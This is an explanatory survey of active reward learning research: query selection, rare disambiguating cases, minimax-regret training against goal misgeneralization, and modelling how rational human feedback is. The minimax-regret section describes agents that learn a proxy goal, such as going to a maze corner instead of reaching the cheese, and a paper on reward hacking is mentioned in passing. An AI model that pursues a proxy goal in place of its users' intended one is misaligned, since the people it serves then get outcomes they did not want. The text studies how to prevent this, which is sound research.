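Better questions save a lot of time when each answer is slow to get. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers assistive devices such as exoskeletons, which people may have to wear for about two minutes before they can judge a setting. The system can choose the setting but not its effects, such as how much energy walking takes. These effects vary from person to person, so the system has to learn both what each setting does to the person and which effects that person prefers.

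Each query asks the person to try a new setting and compare it with the previous one. A system that maximizes ordinary information gain (mutual information) picks the setting whose predicted effects would make the comparison most informative. But if the prediction is wrong, the person may make a different comparison from the one the system intended.

Park and Collins propose a rule called *boundary lookahead*. The system first finds a group of settings that the person might or might not prefer to the current one. For each possible query, it predicts the result, updates its estimates of both the effects and her preferences, and checks how much less uncertain it would be about the whole group:

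score = U(now) − expected U(after the query)

Here U is the average information the system could still gain by comparing a setting in the group with the current one. A query can therefore score well by improving the system's predictions of the effects, even if the answer reveals little about her preferences.

Park and Collins simulated 30 users whose preferences depended on eight effects. The table shows how many queries the system needed to correctly predict 90% of a user's choices between new pairs of outcomes, and how long those queries would take at two minutes each.

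| How the system chose queries | Queries needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Few people would spend 14 hours answering questions. However, the simulated user valued the two options almost equally in many of the test pairs. When Park and Collins left out the closest pairs, boundary lookahead needed only about 50 queries.

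With more effects to learn about, mutual information lost its advantage, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it favored outcomes far from the data, where the candidate reward functions disagreed only because they extrapolated differently. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage. After 1,000 queries, the two rules found about equally good settings when any setting was allowed, but boundary lookahead did better when new restrictions ruled some out. Park and Collins have not yet tested the system on real people, who may not respond as smoothly or consistently as the simulated users.

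### Doubting the right things

All these rules depend on the system's current posterior, so a system that is wrongly confident about something won't ask about it. Suppose the email assistant watched the user delete some old messages and became 99% sure that she follows the one-month rule. It would expect only 0.04 bits of information from asking about the unpaid invoice, so it would probably ask about something else.

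Robots can make this mistake when they learn from demonstrations before asking questions, an approach described in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at various distances. She may not mind how close it gets, or she may have been too busy to control the distance. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) points out that the demonstrations look the same in both cases. Most methods assume she doesn't mind.

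The paper proposes a way to find the features a person may have neglected. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations, some by policies that try to control the feature and some by policies that ignore it. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

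When a person has found some features hard to demonstrate, *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker and colleagues, has the robot ask her for comparisons instead. The robot keeps what it learned about the features she demonstrated consistently and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It discards what it inferred about the neglected features and treats all their possible weights as equally likely. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about those features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it asks about them. It also tells her which features it is unsure about and asks her to focus on them.

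Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes. In one, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove, and in the other it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. The researchers scored each method by the reward of the motions it ranked highest. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, correcting the posterior in this way raised the score by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination.

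Much of the gain seems to have come from discarding misleading conclusions, since a method that focused its questions on the neglected features but kept the original posterior learned more slowly. Discarding conclusions can also do harm. When the diagnosis wrongly listed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot lost good information and started with a worse estimate.

Twelve people then took part in a study based on the coffee scene. Each tried the standard and corrected posteriors, both with and without the robot's explanation of what to focus on. In each condition, they did two tasks and answered ten questions per task. The corrected posterior and the explanation each improved what the robot learned by similar amounts, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100.

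The study doesn't show how well the whole method would work with real teachers. The demonstrations came from a simulated person rather than the participants, and the researchers told the robot which feature that person had neglected. The researchers also told the participants what the robot's four objectives should be, so the participants were not expressing their own preferences.

Focusing on one feature also has drawbacks. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the robot with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. For example, the simulated person's answers were based only on the distance to the laptop, so they didn't show how to balance that distance against keeping the cup upright. As the robot became surer that the laptop mattered, it gave the other features too little weight. Some human participants disliked the narrow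 focus, and the group showed no clear preference for having explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot resolves its doubts, but they have not tested this.

Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group who gave demonstrations by moving a robot arm by hand rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant. A system can also vary the form of feedback it requests. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a robot that chooses between approvals, corrections, rankings, demonstrations and other forms based on how informative each has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond.

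In a final test, Merker and colleagues had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen, using rewards it had learned in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the standard method still brought the knife too close to it after ten questions, while the corrected method kept it away. But few of the motions available for comparison stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so few questions could teach the robot to balance the two, and a better rule for choosing questions could not have added more.

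## How can a system find disambiguating cases that almost never occur?

A system can only choose good questions from the cases available to it. If the email assistant knows both rival rules, it can search the inbox for a message on which they disagree, and one answer about the unpaid invoice will largely settle which rule is right. The search is much harder when the system doesn't know the rival goals, because it doesn't know what kind of unusual case to look for.

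### Fifty possible exceptions

Suppose the user wants her old messages deleted, except perhaps for one kind. The messages fall into 50 kinds, such as receipts, travel bookings and letters from her children's school, and each kind makes up 2% of the total. If the assistant asks about an old receipt and she says to delete it, her answer rules out an exception for receipts but not for any of the other 49 kinds. To be sure that she has no exception, the assistant has to ask at least 50 questions, however well it chooses them. If it asked about messages at random, it would need about 225 questions on average to cover every kind, so choosing well reduces the number only by a factor of four or five.

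*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) proves a general result. If a goal has N rivals, and each disagrees with it on a separate set of cases, a learner that has to get all of these goals right needs at least N answers for some of them. Looking through more unlabelled cases doesn't reduce this number. If each possible exception covered 0.1% of the mail instead of 2%, the assistant might need 1,000 answers.

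Other doubts take far fewer questions to resolve. Suppose the assistant knows that the user deletes messages older than a certain age but doesn't know the age. It can sort 1,000 messages by date and halve the possible cutoffs with each question, so ten questions are enough.

Dasgupta's *splitting index*, ρ, measures where a problem lies between these extremes. Let ε be the error rate the learner will accept. If two goals disagree on more than a fraction ε of cases, the learner has to break up the pair by eliminating at least one of them. A case splits a set of such pairs well if *either* answer would break up at least a fraction ρ of them. When only the cutoff is in doubt, there is always a message that breaks up at least half the pairs, whichever answer comes back. With the 50 exceptions, we can pair "no exception" with each possible exception. The answer "delete it" then breaks up one pair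 in 50, so ρ is only 1/50.

Suppose that, for some set of pairs, fewer than a fraction τ of all cases split the set well. A learner that reaches error ε with more than 75% confidence, whichever goal the person has, must either look through at least 1/τ unlabelled cases or ask at least 1/ρ questions. If it looks through fewer than 1/τ cases, there is at least a one-in-four chance that none of them splits the pairs well. When none does, every question it could ask has an answer that breaks up few pairs, and for some goals the person will keep giving such answers.

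A prior over the goals does not remove this trade-off. *Targeted active learning for probabilistic models* (2022) proves a similar bound for learners that start with a prior. If travel bookings are a likely exception and old newsletters an unlikely one, the assistant can ask about travel bookings first and will often finish early. But to rule out every unlikely exception with certainty, it still has to ask about each one.

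Looking through more cases does help if a few rare ones split the pairs unusually well. Dasgupta gives a geometric example, and the inbox could contain something similar. Suppose it holds a few archive files that each contain about 25 kinds of message, and the user would keep an archive if she wanted anything in it. Six archives with suitable contents would identify her exception, because each answer rules out about half the possibilities. If only one message in 10,000 is a suitable archive, the assistant has to look through about 60,000 messages to ask six questions.

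The assistant could also ask whether she wants to keep anything from a list of 25 kinds. The bound applies only to answers about single cases, so it doesn't cover this kind of question. But she would have to think of her exception without seeing an example, and people who forget to mention an exception in their instructions may forget it here too.

### When choosing questions gives no advantage

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, generalise the 50 exceptions into a *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of cases where some goal has, for each case, a rival that disagrees with it on that case and no other in the set. If the person makes no errors, a learner in the worst case needs at least about as many answers as the star number or 1/ε, whichever is smaller.

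A single cutoff has a star number of 2. A rule with both a start and an end, such as "keep everything from the months when I was buying a house", has an infinite star number. So do rules that compare a weighted sum of two or more features with a cutoff. For both kinds of rule, choosing which questions to ask is essentially no better in the worst case than asking at random.

The user's case may be easier than the worst case. If the house purchase accounts for 20% of her mail, about five random questions will find a message from that period, and two binary searches will then find its start and end. If it accounts for 0.1%, finding the first message takes about 1,000 questions, but the binary searches are no harder. Nearly all the questions needed to learn a rare exception are spent finding one example of it. If she happens to mention that she still needs the surveyor's report, the assistant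 can skip most of them.

Knowing that exceptions can't be very small also helps. Hanneke and Yang calculate that if the period must cover at least a fraction w of the cases, the star number is about 2/w. For periods that cover at least 10% of the mail, the star number is between 20 and 22.

Other results are more favourable to active learning. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves that, when the labels contain no errors, any passive learning method has an active version that eventually needs fewer labels for every nontrivial goal. This is compatible with the 50 exceptions because the improvement may begin only after the learner has found the exception. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) extends this advantage to problems where no candidate fits the labels perfectly. The main term in the number of labels shrinks in proportion to the best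 candidate's error rate, so active learning can need far fewer labels if that candidate is wrong on 5% of cases.

Active learning has often brought only modest gains in practice. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that it improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling when labels were few. Techniques that make better use of existing data, such as creating altered copies of labelled examples, improved them by up to 60%. But average results reveal little about rare cases, because correctly handling an exception that makes up 2% of cases can add at most two percentage points to overall accuracy, even if it is the exception the user cares about most.

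Choosing which items to review also matters less when people can check nearly all of them. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), reviewers corrected a system that looks for defects in manufactured objects. Choosing the items made no significant difference to final accuracy in any of 15 categories, because the reviewers had time to get through all the system's errors in either order. For metal nuts, choosing did let the system reach its best performance in four rounds instead of nine.

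### Inventing behaviour for a person to judge

A system that can create situations doesn't have to wait for rare ones. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs a difficult problem with d features in which choosing the situations reduces a standard measure of the data required to at most 8/d of its former value, or a tenth with 80 features. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes asking a person for a demonstration in the new environment where her feedback will be most informative, whatever it turns out to be.

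Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, go further with ReQueST, a method that invents whole sequences of behaviour and asks a person to judge them. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a train will hit the people on its track unless the driver diverts it to another. Some people want to minimise deaths, while others think it wrong to divert the train towards anyone. Both groups agree if either track is empty, or if the current track has fewer people. They disagree if the other track has people on it but the current track has more. A training set may contain no such case, so ReQueST would create one.

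ReQueST first explores an environment at random, without a person, and trains a simulator on what happens. The simulator includes a model of the starting situations and a model of what each action leads to. The system then searches for the sequence of behaviour s with the highest value of

J(s) + λ · log p(s)

Here J(s) measures how useful a judgement of the sequence s would be, and p(s) is the probability of s according to the simulator. A larger λ makes the sequences more realistic. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system retrains an ensemble of four reward models on the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied, and then an agent plans with the learned rewards.

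Ideally, J would be the value of information, but that is impractical to calculate, and the system doesn't know where the agent will eventually work. Reddy and colleagues instead use four substitutes, and the system produces one sequence for each.

| Behaviour the system looks for | Purpose of asking about it |
|---|---|
| Most uncertain: the reward models disagree most | Settle what the labels so far leave open |
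| Highest predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the models wrongly consider good |
| Lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Most novel: furthest from any labelled behaviour | Cover areas where the models' uncertainty is itself unreliable |

Asking about the actions with the highest predicted reward can expose errors that all the models in an ensemble share. In the earlier example, all five reward models gave a high score to deleting an old email that contained a ticket for next week's flight. An assistant that asked only about messages on which the models disagreed would never ask about the ticket, but one that asked about the deletions it rated highest might well do so.

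Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap in the upper right. In training it started in the lower left, where it rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. With two other methods, the simulated users gave feedback only on positions an agent had visited in training. Those methods didn't learn to recognise any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

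The questions also corrected a wrong generalisation. The initial demonstrations went from neutral positions in the lower left to good ones further up and to the right, so the reward models predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal. ReQueST's first questions about behaviour with high predicted rewards therefore focused on the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled this behaviour neutral, and after a few more questions the predicted rewards were highest inside the goal region.

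The best kind of question depended on the task. On the map and in a test with handwritten digits, leaving out questions about the most uncertain behaviour reduced performance. In a car-racing game, leaving out questions about the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward reduced performance the most, because the car seldom left the road unless the system looked for cases where it did.

How realistic the invented cases should be also depended on the task. On the map, the system had to be able to invent positions that the agent couldn't reach in one step. In the racing game, realistic sequences worked best, partly because unrealistic ones can be hard for people to interpret. On the map and in the digit test, ReQueST lost its advantage over asking about real behaviour when the researchers tested it in the training situations, and it sometimes did worse. In the racing game, it did better even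 though the training and test situations were the same, mostly because the other methods' queries covered too narrow a range of driving and rarely included unsafe driving.

The method depends on a simulator that can produce the rare case. In the digit test, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but Reddy and colleagues had trained the simulator on all ten. In the map test, they programmed the rules of movement by hand, and the system could ask about the agent at any location. A simulator trained only on newsletters would probably not generate an unpaid invoice. Exploring at random to train a simulator may also be dangerous in the real world, so Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

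Inventing cases doesn't remove the need for 50 questions either. The assistant can invent as many receipts, travel bookings and school letters as it likes, but each answer still rules out only one exception. To need fewer questions, it would have to invent a case like the archives, where one answer covers many kinds at once.

### Levels that expose a proxy goal

An agent that learns by trial and error may need many disambiguating cases before its behaviour changes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study how training can find these cases and produce more of them in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Their agents train in many *levels*, such as mazes with different layouts.

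A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than a chosen amount C below the best possible score on the intended goal. The definition is deliberately one-sided because its purpose is to identify levels where training could penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy goal.

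Ordinary training tries to maximise the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Because training is never perfect, suppose it may stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels, α, is at most ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. Such a policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If distinguishing levels later make up a share β of the levels the agent meets, the policy's average score will be more than βC below the best.

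Suppose an agent should find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner and never finds the cheese elsewhere scores 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of a perfect score, the developer may get this agent, which will score 0 if the cheese is always somewhere else after training. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, since that depends on the inductive bias of the training method.

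The remedy is to train the agent for low regret instead of a high average score. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score in that level minus the agent's score.

Under the *minimax expected regret* objective, an adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the agent the highest expected regret, and the agent is trained to keep this maximum as low as possible. The agent that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.01 on the original levels, but it has a regret of 1 on other levels that the adversary can choose.

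Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its score will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly and have no regret. A policy within ε of this ideal therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on any mix. Conversely, any policy that scores within ε of the best possible on every mix meets the minimax standard.

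An adversary that looked for the lowest *score* would be much less useful. It could choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese, and the agent has nothing to learn from these because every policy scores 0. Regret in these mazes is also 0, so an adversary that looks for high regret wouldn't choose them.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. If the email assistant can't tell a paid invoice from an unpaid one, no policy will handle both correctly, so some regret is unavoidable. An adversary could concentrate on these messages, which would give the assistant no reason to reduce smaller regrets elsewhere.

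### Three maze tasks

In practice, training can only approximate the minimax objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods of *environment design*, in which a program adjusts the training levels as the agent learns. The first kept a store of levels, replaced those with low estimated regret, and trained the agent on the rest. The second did the same but also made small random edits to the stored levels. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary training on three tasks, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 10% down to one in 100,000. The table shows roughly what share ordinary training needed to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

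| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | Cheese and dish in different places | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

With fewer distinguishing levels, the agents still navigated the mazes well but pursued the proxy goal. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

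The regret-seeking methods usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, all of them worked when these levels made up 1% of the original mix, and some worked with less. They succeeded by training the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the mix. Training took nearly twice as long because the program also had to run the agent in levels just to estimate its regret.

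The methods' success depended on how accurately they estimated regret. The best possible score in a level is normally unknown, so the researchers used the agent's highest score there so far. In the keys task, the distinguishing levels had few chests to find, so the agent seldom did well in them by chance. Its highest score was therefore low, which made the estimated regret low too, and the program passed over the levels the agent most needed. As a result, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly, the same method succeeded in all three tasks, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

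A program that only selects levels can't make a kind of level more common if it never appears. In the main tests, edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but could not create one from a non-distinguishing level. When edits could also move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, the method worked even if the original mix had no distinguishing levels. The method didn't require anyone to label levels as distinguishing or identify the proxy goal, but someone had to build an editor that could move the cheese.

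### When the reward is wrong or people are unsure

These results depend on the reward being correct in the rare levels. In the mazes this was easy to ensure, because a program awarded points for reaching the cheese wherever it was. Real reward functions are least reliable in unusual situations, as the lava examples showed.

If the reward is wrong in these rare cases, searching for high regret can make the system's behavior worse. Suppose a developer trains the email assistant in simulated inboxes and rewards it for following the user's written rule to delete anything over a month old. Under this reward, the assistant has high regret whenever it keeps an old unpaid invoice, so the adversary will fill the training with such invoices until the assistant reliably deletes them. Without the adversary, these invoices might have been too rare for the assistant to learn to delete them.

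Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as undetermined there. A method could do this by looking for levels where the best policy for one candidate goal has high regret under another, and asking a person about some of them before training on any. This would combine the search for regret with ReQueST's questions. It would also keep the person's workload manageable, since no one could judge all of the 200 million or more steps for which the maze agents trained.

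People may be unsure about these cases too, partly because they have rarely had to think about them. If the email user gives the right answer only 55% of the time, reaching odds of 19 to 1 takes about 150 answers on average. A system that looks for uncertain cases may keep returning to such questions, as the agent did with the jail. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this "noise-seeking" behaviour and avoids it by letting the learner decline to classify a case. The learner is guaranteed to decline only when the possible labels are almost equally likely to be right, and it needs exponentially fewer labels than one that must always decide.

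The email assistant could abstain by recording that the user has no settled view on, say, receipts for things she no longer owns. It could then use its remaining questions to ask about the kinds of message she does have a view on.

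## How much can one rare answer prove?

When the assistant finds a message on which the two email rules disagree, it may get only one or two answers about it. A mistake in the only answer about the unpaid invoice can lead the assistant to follow the wrong rule, whereas one among a thousand ratings would hardly matter.

Suppose the user's past deletions have convinced the assistant, at odds of 99 to 1, that she follows the one-month rule. It asks about the invoice anyway, and she says to keep it. She answers correctly 95% of the time, so her answer favours the dealt-with rule by 19 to 1. The odds for the one-month rule fall to 99/19, or about 5 to 1, so it is still 84% likely. A second such answer, about another message on which the rules disagree, would bring the total evidence to 19 × 19 = 361 to 1 and make the dealt-with rule 78% likely.

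That calculation treats her mistakes as independent, but one misunderstanding could affect both answers. For example, she may think "delete" means removing a message from her phone but not from her computer. If all her mistakes come from a shared misunderstanding like this, the second answer adds nothing, and the pair is worth only 19 to 1. Even a 1% chance that she has misunderstood both questions matters. If separate slips bring her error rate on each question to 5%, two matching answers are worth about 78 to 1. The assistant would therefore learn more by wording the second question differently.

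Her 95% accuracy is also an average. She could be right 96% of the time on messages where the rules agree and 50% of the time on the others, and still average 95%. Her answer about the invoice would then prove nothing. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which two possible worlds have different rewards only in a small share of situations, and feedback is unreliable in those same situations. The difficulty depends on how common those situations are, how biased the feedback on them is, and how much a policy suited to the wrong world would lose there.

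A mistaken answer does the most damage if the system discards every goal that the answer contradicts, because it may permanently discard the intended one. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) studies how to learn the goal when an unknown number of answers are false.

### How rational should the system assume people are?

In the Boltzmann model, the number β determines how much an answer proves. Halving β has the same effect as halving the difference in reward between the options. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which this lowers people's accuracy on a comparison from 90% to 75%. For the email user, accuracy would fall from 95% to 81%, and one answer would count as about 4-to-1 evidence instead of 19-to-1.

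Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured what happens when a system gets β wrong. Simulated people taught an agent how much they valued each of four colours of tile on a 10 × 10 grid. They demonstrated routes, chose between pairs of routes, or stopped the agent partway along one. Behaviour alone can't separate preferences from irrationality, so the researchers first estimated β by telling each person which reward function to act on, using four functions and five pieces of feedback for each. The system then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback, using the fitted β, the common default of 1, or the true value.

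When people made many mistakes, the default led to much worse results than the fitted value, which worked about as well as the true one. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option that is 3 points worse under her goal but would be 3 points better under a rival goal. If the system assumes β is 1, her choice favours the rival goal by 20 to 1; if it assumes 0.2, by only 1.8 to 1. If a person never errs, her intended goal is among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the system assumes, so a low value mainly makes the system less confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a low value if the system can't estimate β accurately.

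A low guess for β, the person's assumed level of rationality, can still cause problems when the system also chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one test, where people were very reliable at comparisons and very unreliable at demonstrations, using the right values of β was particularly important for that choice. The best kind of feedback can depend on β even if people are equally reliable at all of them. Demonstrations gave the most information when people were highly rational, but comparisons gave more when they were not. A careless demonstrator can do many uninformative things, whereas a comparison can be limited to two options worth distinguishing.

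Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. When simulated people undervalued later rewards and gave too much weight to the most intense moments, fitting β reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random. A system that knew the exact biases reached 0.05. But fitting β gave no improvement when simulated people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β varied more between reward functions, so a value fitted to one was less accurate for the next.

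In a study with seven people, the controls for giving demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made no real difference to what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the system could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. This kind of calibration may be hard to repeat elsewhere because it requires people to act on a goal that someone else has given them.

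### When reliability changes from one question to the next

The email assistant could estimate the user's error rate from newsletters, where both rules give the same answer, but she may be less reliable about invoices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' demographics and psychological traits were of little use in predicting how inconsistent they would be. Inconsistency seemed to depend on the combination of person and topic. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues cites a 2026 model that lets β vary between types of context.

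*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for every comparison. A language model estimates how likely it is that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as clinging to the first number mentioned. The more likely this is, the less weight the comparison gets. The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger such biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Models trained with a fixed β fell below 2%, while the model trained with adjusted weights reached 67.6%. A fixed β failed because it gave correct and biased labels the same weight.

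The improvement depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. These questions also had known correct answers, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its judgements tended to be backwards. There is no known correct answer for what the email user wants done with her invoice. A judge that discounts her answer might be correcting a mistake or overruling a preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

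### What mistakes reveal about the size of a preference

A system with several teachers can choose which one to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less rational teacher can be more informative than the most rational one.

Suppose the system knows that option A is better than option B, but not whether the difference is 1 point or 3. A teacher with β = 10 will pick A practically every time in either case, so the system can't learn the size of the difference from the answers. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 point and 95% of the time if it is 3. In 20 answers, this teacher would pick B about five times in the first case and about once in the second. The system needs to know the size of a preference when it weighs one thing against another, such as the risk of losing an invoice against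 the nuisance of ten undeleted newsletters.

Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. The teachers compared restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. For each of 100 questions, the system picked the teacher whose answer should leave the smallest error in its estimate of the reward function. This worked better than always asking the most rational teacher. The system tended to ask highly rational teachers first, to learn which features people liked, and then less rational ones, to learn how much people liked those features.

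The result assumes that the system knows each teacher's β and that all the teachers want the same thing. It also wouldn't help with the email user, who makes mistakes 5% of the time however much she cares. If the system can ask only once or twice about a rare case, it can't measure an error rate, so it should usually ask the most reliable person available.

### Answers that depend on beliefs

A careful answer can still mislead the system if it depends on what the person expects to happen. The email user might approve deleting the unpaid invoice because she thinks the supplier will send a reminder. If the assistant concludes that she follows the one-month rule, it will also delete invoices from suppliers who never send reminders.

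*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies this problem in comparisons between short clips of behaviour. In its example, two people want a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly. The first thinks there is a dead end on the left, so she will prefer a clip in which the robot goes the other way. The second thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, so she may prefer the clip in which it goes left. If the system knows that the left is a dead end and assumes that the second person knows it too, it may infer that she sees some reward in going there.

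Marklund and Van Roy instead model the person as giving each clip the score

score = rewards during the clip + V(final state)

Here V is her own estimate of the rewards that will follow. The system learns both the reward function and V from her choices. Under certain assumptions about how her beliefs affect those choices, the paper proves that the learned reward function captures her goal even if her beliefs are false.

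In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the opposite side. The system recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than most people would answer.

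Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state. V is then the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. This helped most when the simulated person thought some final states were much better than others. The email assistant could likewise describe two ways of handling the invoice that both end with the bill paid and the message gone. In one, the invoice stays in the inbox until she pays it, and in the other she has to retrieve it from the trash first. Her choice would no longer depend on whether she expects a reminder. Marklund and Van Roy tested only simulated people who chose exactly as the model assumes.

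People can also be wrong about what the system has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes fitting a reward function to what the evaluator *believed* had happened, then applying it to what actually happened. If the user approved a list of deletions because she thought it contained only paid invoices, this method would count her approval in favour of deleting paid invoices. The method requires a good enough model of her beliefs.

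### When no candidate is right

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidate goals the system has considered, even if none of them is right. Suppose the user actually wants to keep anything she might need for her taxes, which neither email rule describes. The assistant asks about ten disputed messages, and her answers fit the dealt-with rule six times and the one-month rule four times. That two-answer lead multiplies the odds by 19 twice, giving 361 to 1 in favour of the dealt-with rule. But if that rule were right, she would have made four mistakes in ten answers, and someone with a 5% error rate makes four or more mistakes in only about one in a thousand sets of ten.

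The assistant can detect the problem by checking how well its best candidate explains her answers. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot does this by inferring β together with the goal. If some candidate explains the person's behaviour well, the robot assigns high probability to that candidate with a high β. If every candidate fits only with a low β, the robot infers that it doesn't understand what the person wants. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on.

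In one experiment, a robot moved a cup from a shelf to a table and considered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot did not consider. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the goals, at the lowest values of β. Twelve people then gave demonstrations on a real robot arm. When they tried to avoid the laptop, which the robot did consider, it identified the right goal with fairly high confidence.

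For physical corrections, the robot compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features in the same way. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down. Someone trying to keep the cup upright may also lower it a little, but uses far more force than that requires. A robot with a fixed β treated these pushes as evidence about the distance to the table, and its movements began to oscillate. A robot that estimated β learned much less from them and moved smoothly, although it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

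Poor fit is hard to detect from sparse feedback. The email user's first unexpected answer would look like an ordinary slip. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing goal for noise, especially if it considers so many goals that one of them will fit almost any single input. It takes much more feedback to show that no goal fits all of it. A low β could mean either that the person is careless or that the right goal is missing. Asking about the same message again could help distinguish the two, because a careless user would change her answer more often than a user with an unlisted goal.

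### When two sources conflict

Different kinds of feedback can each strongly suggest a different goal. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say so only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A system that infers one goal from her words and a conflicting one from her choices has misunderstood at least one of them.

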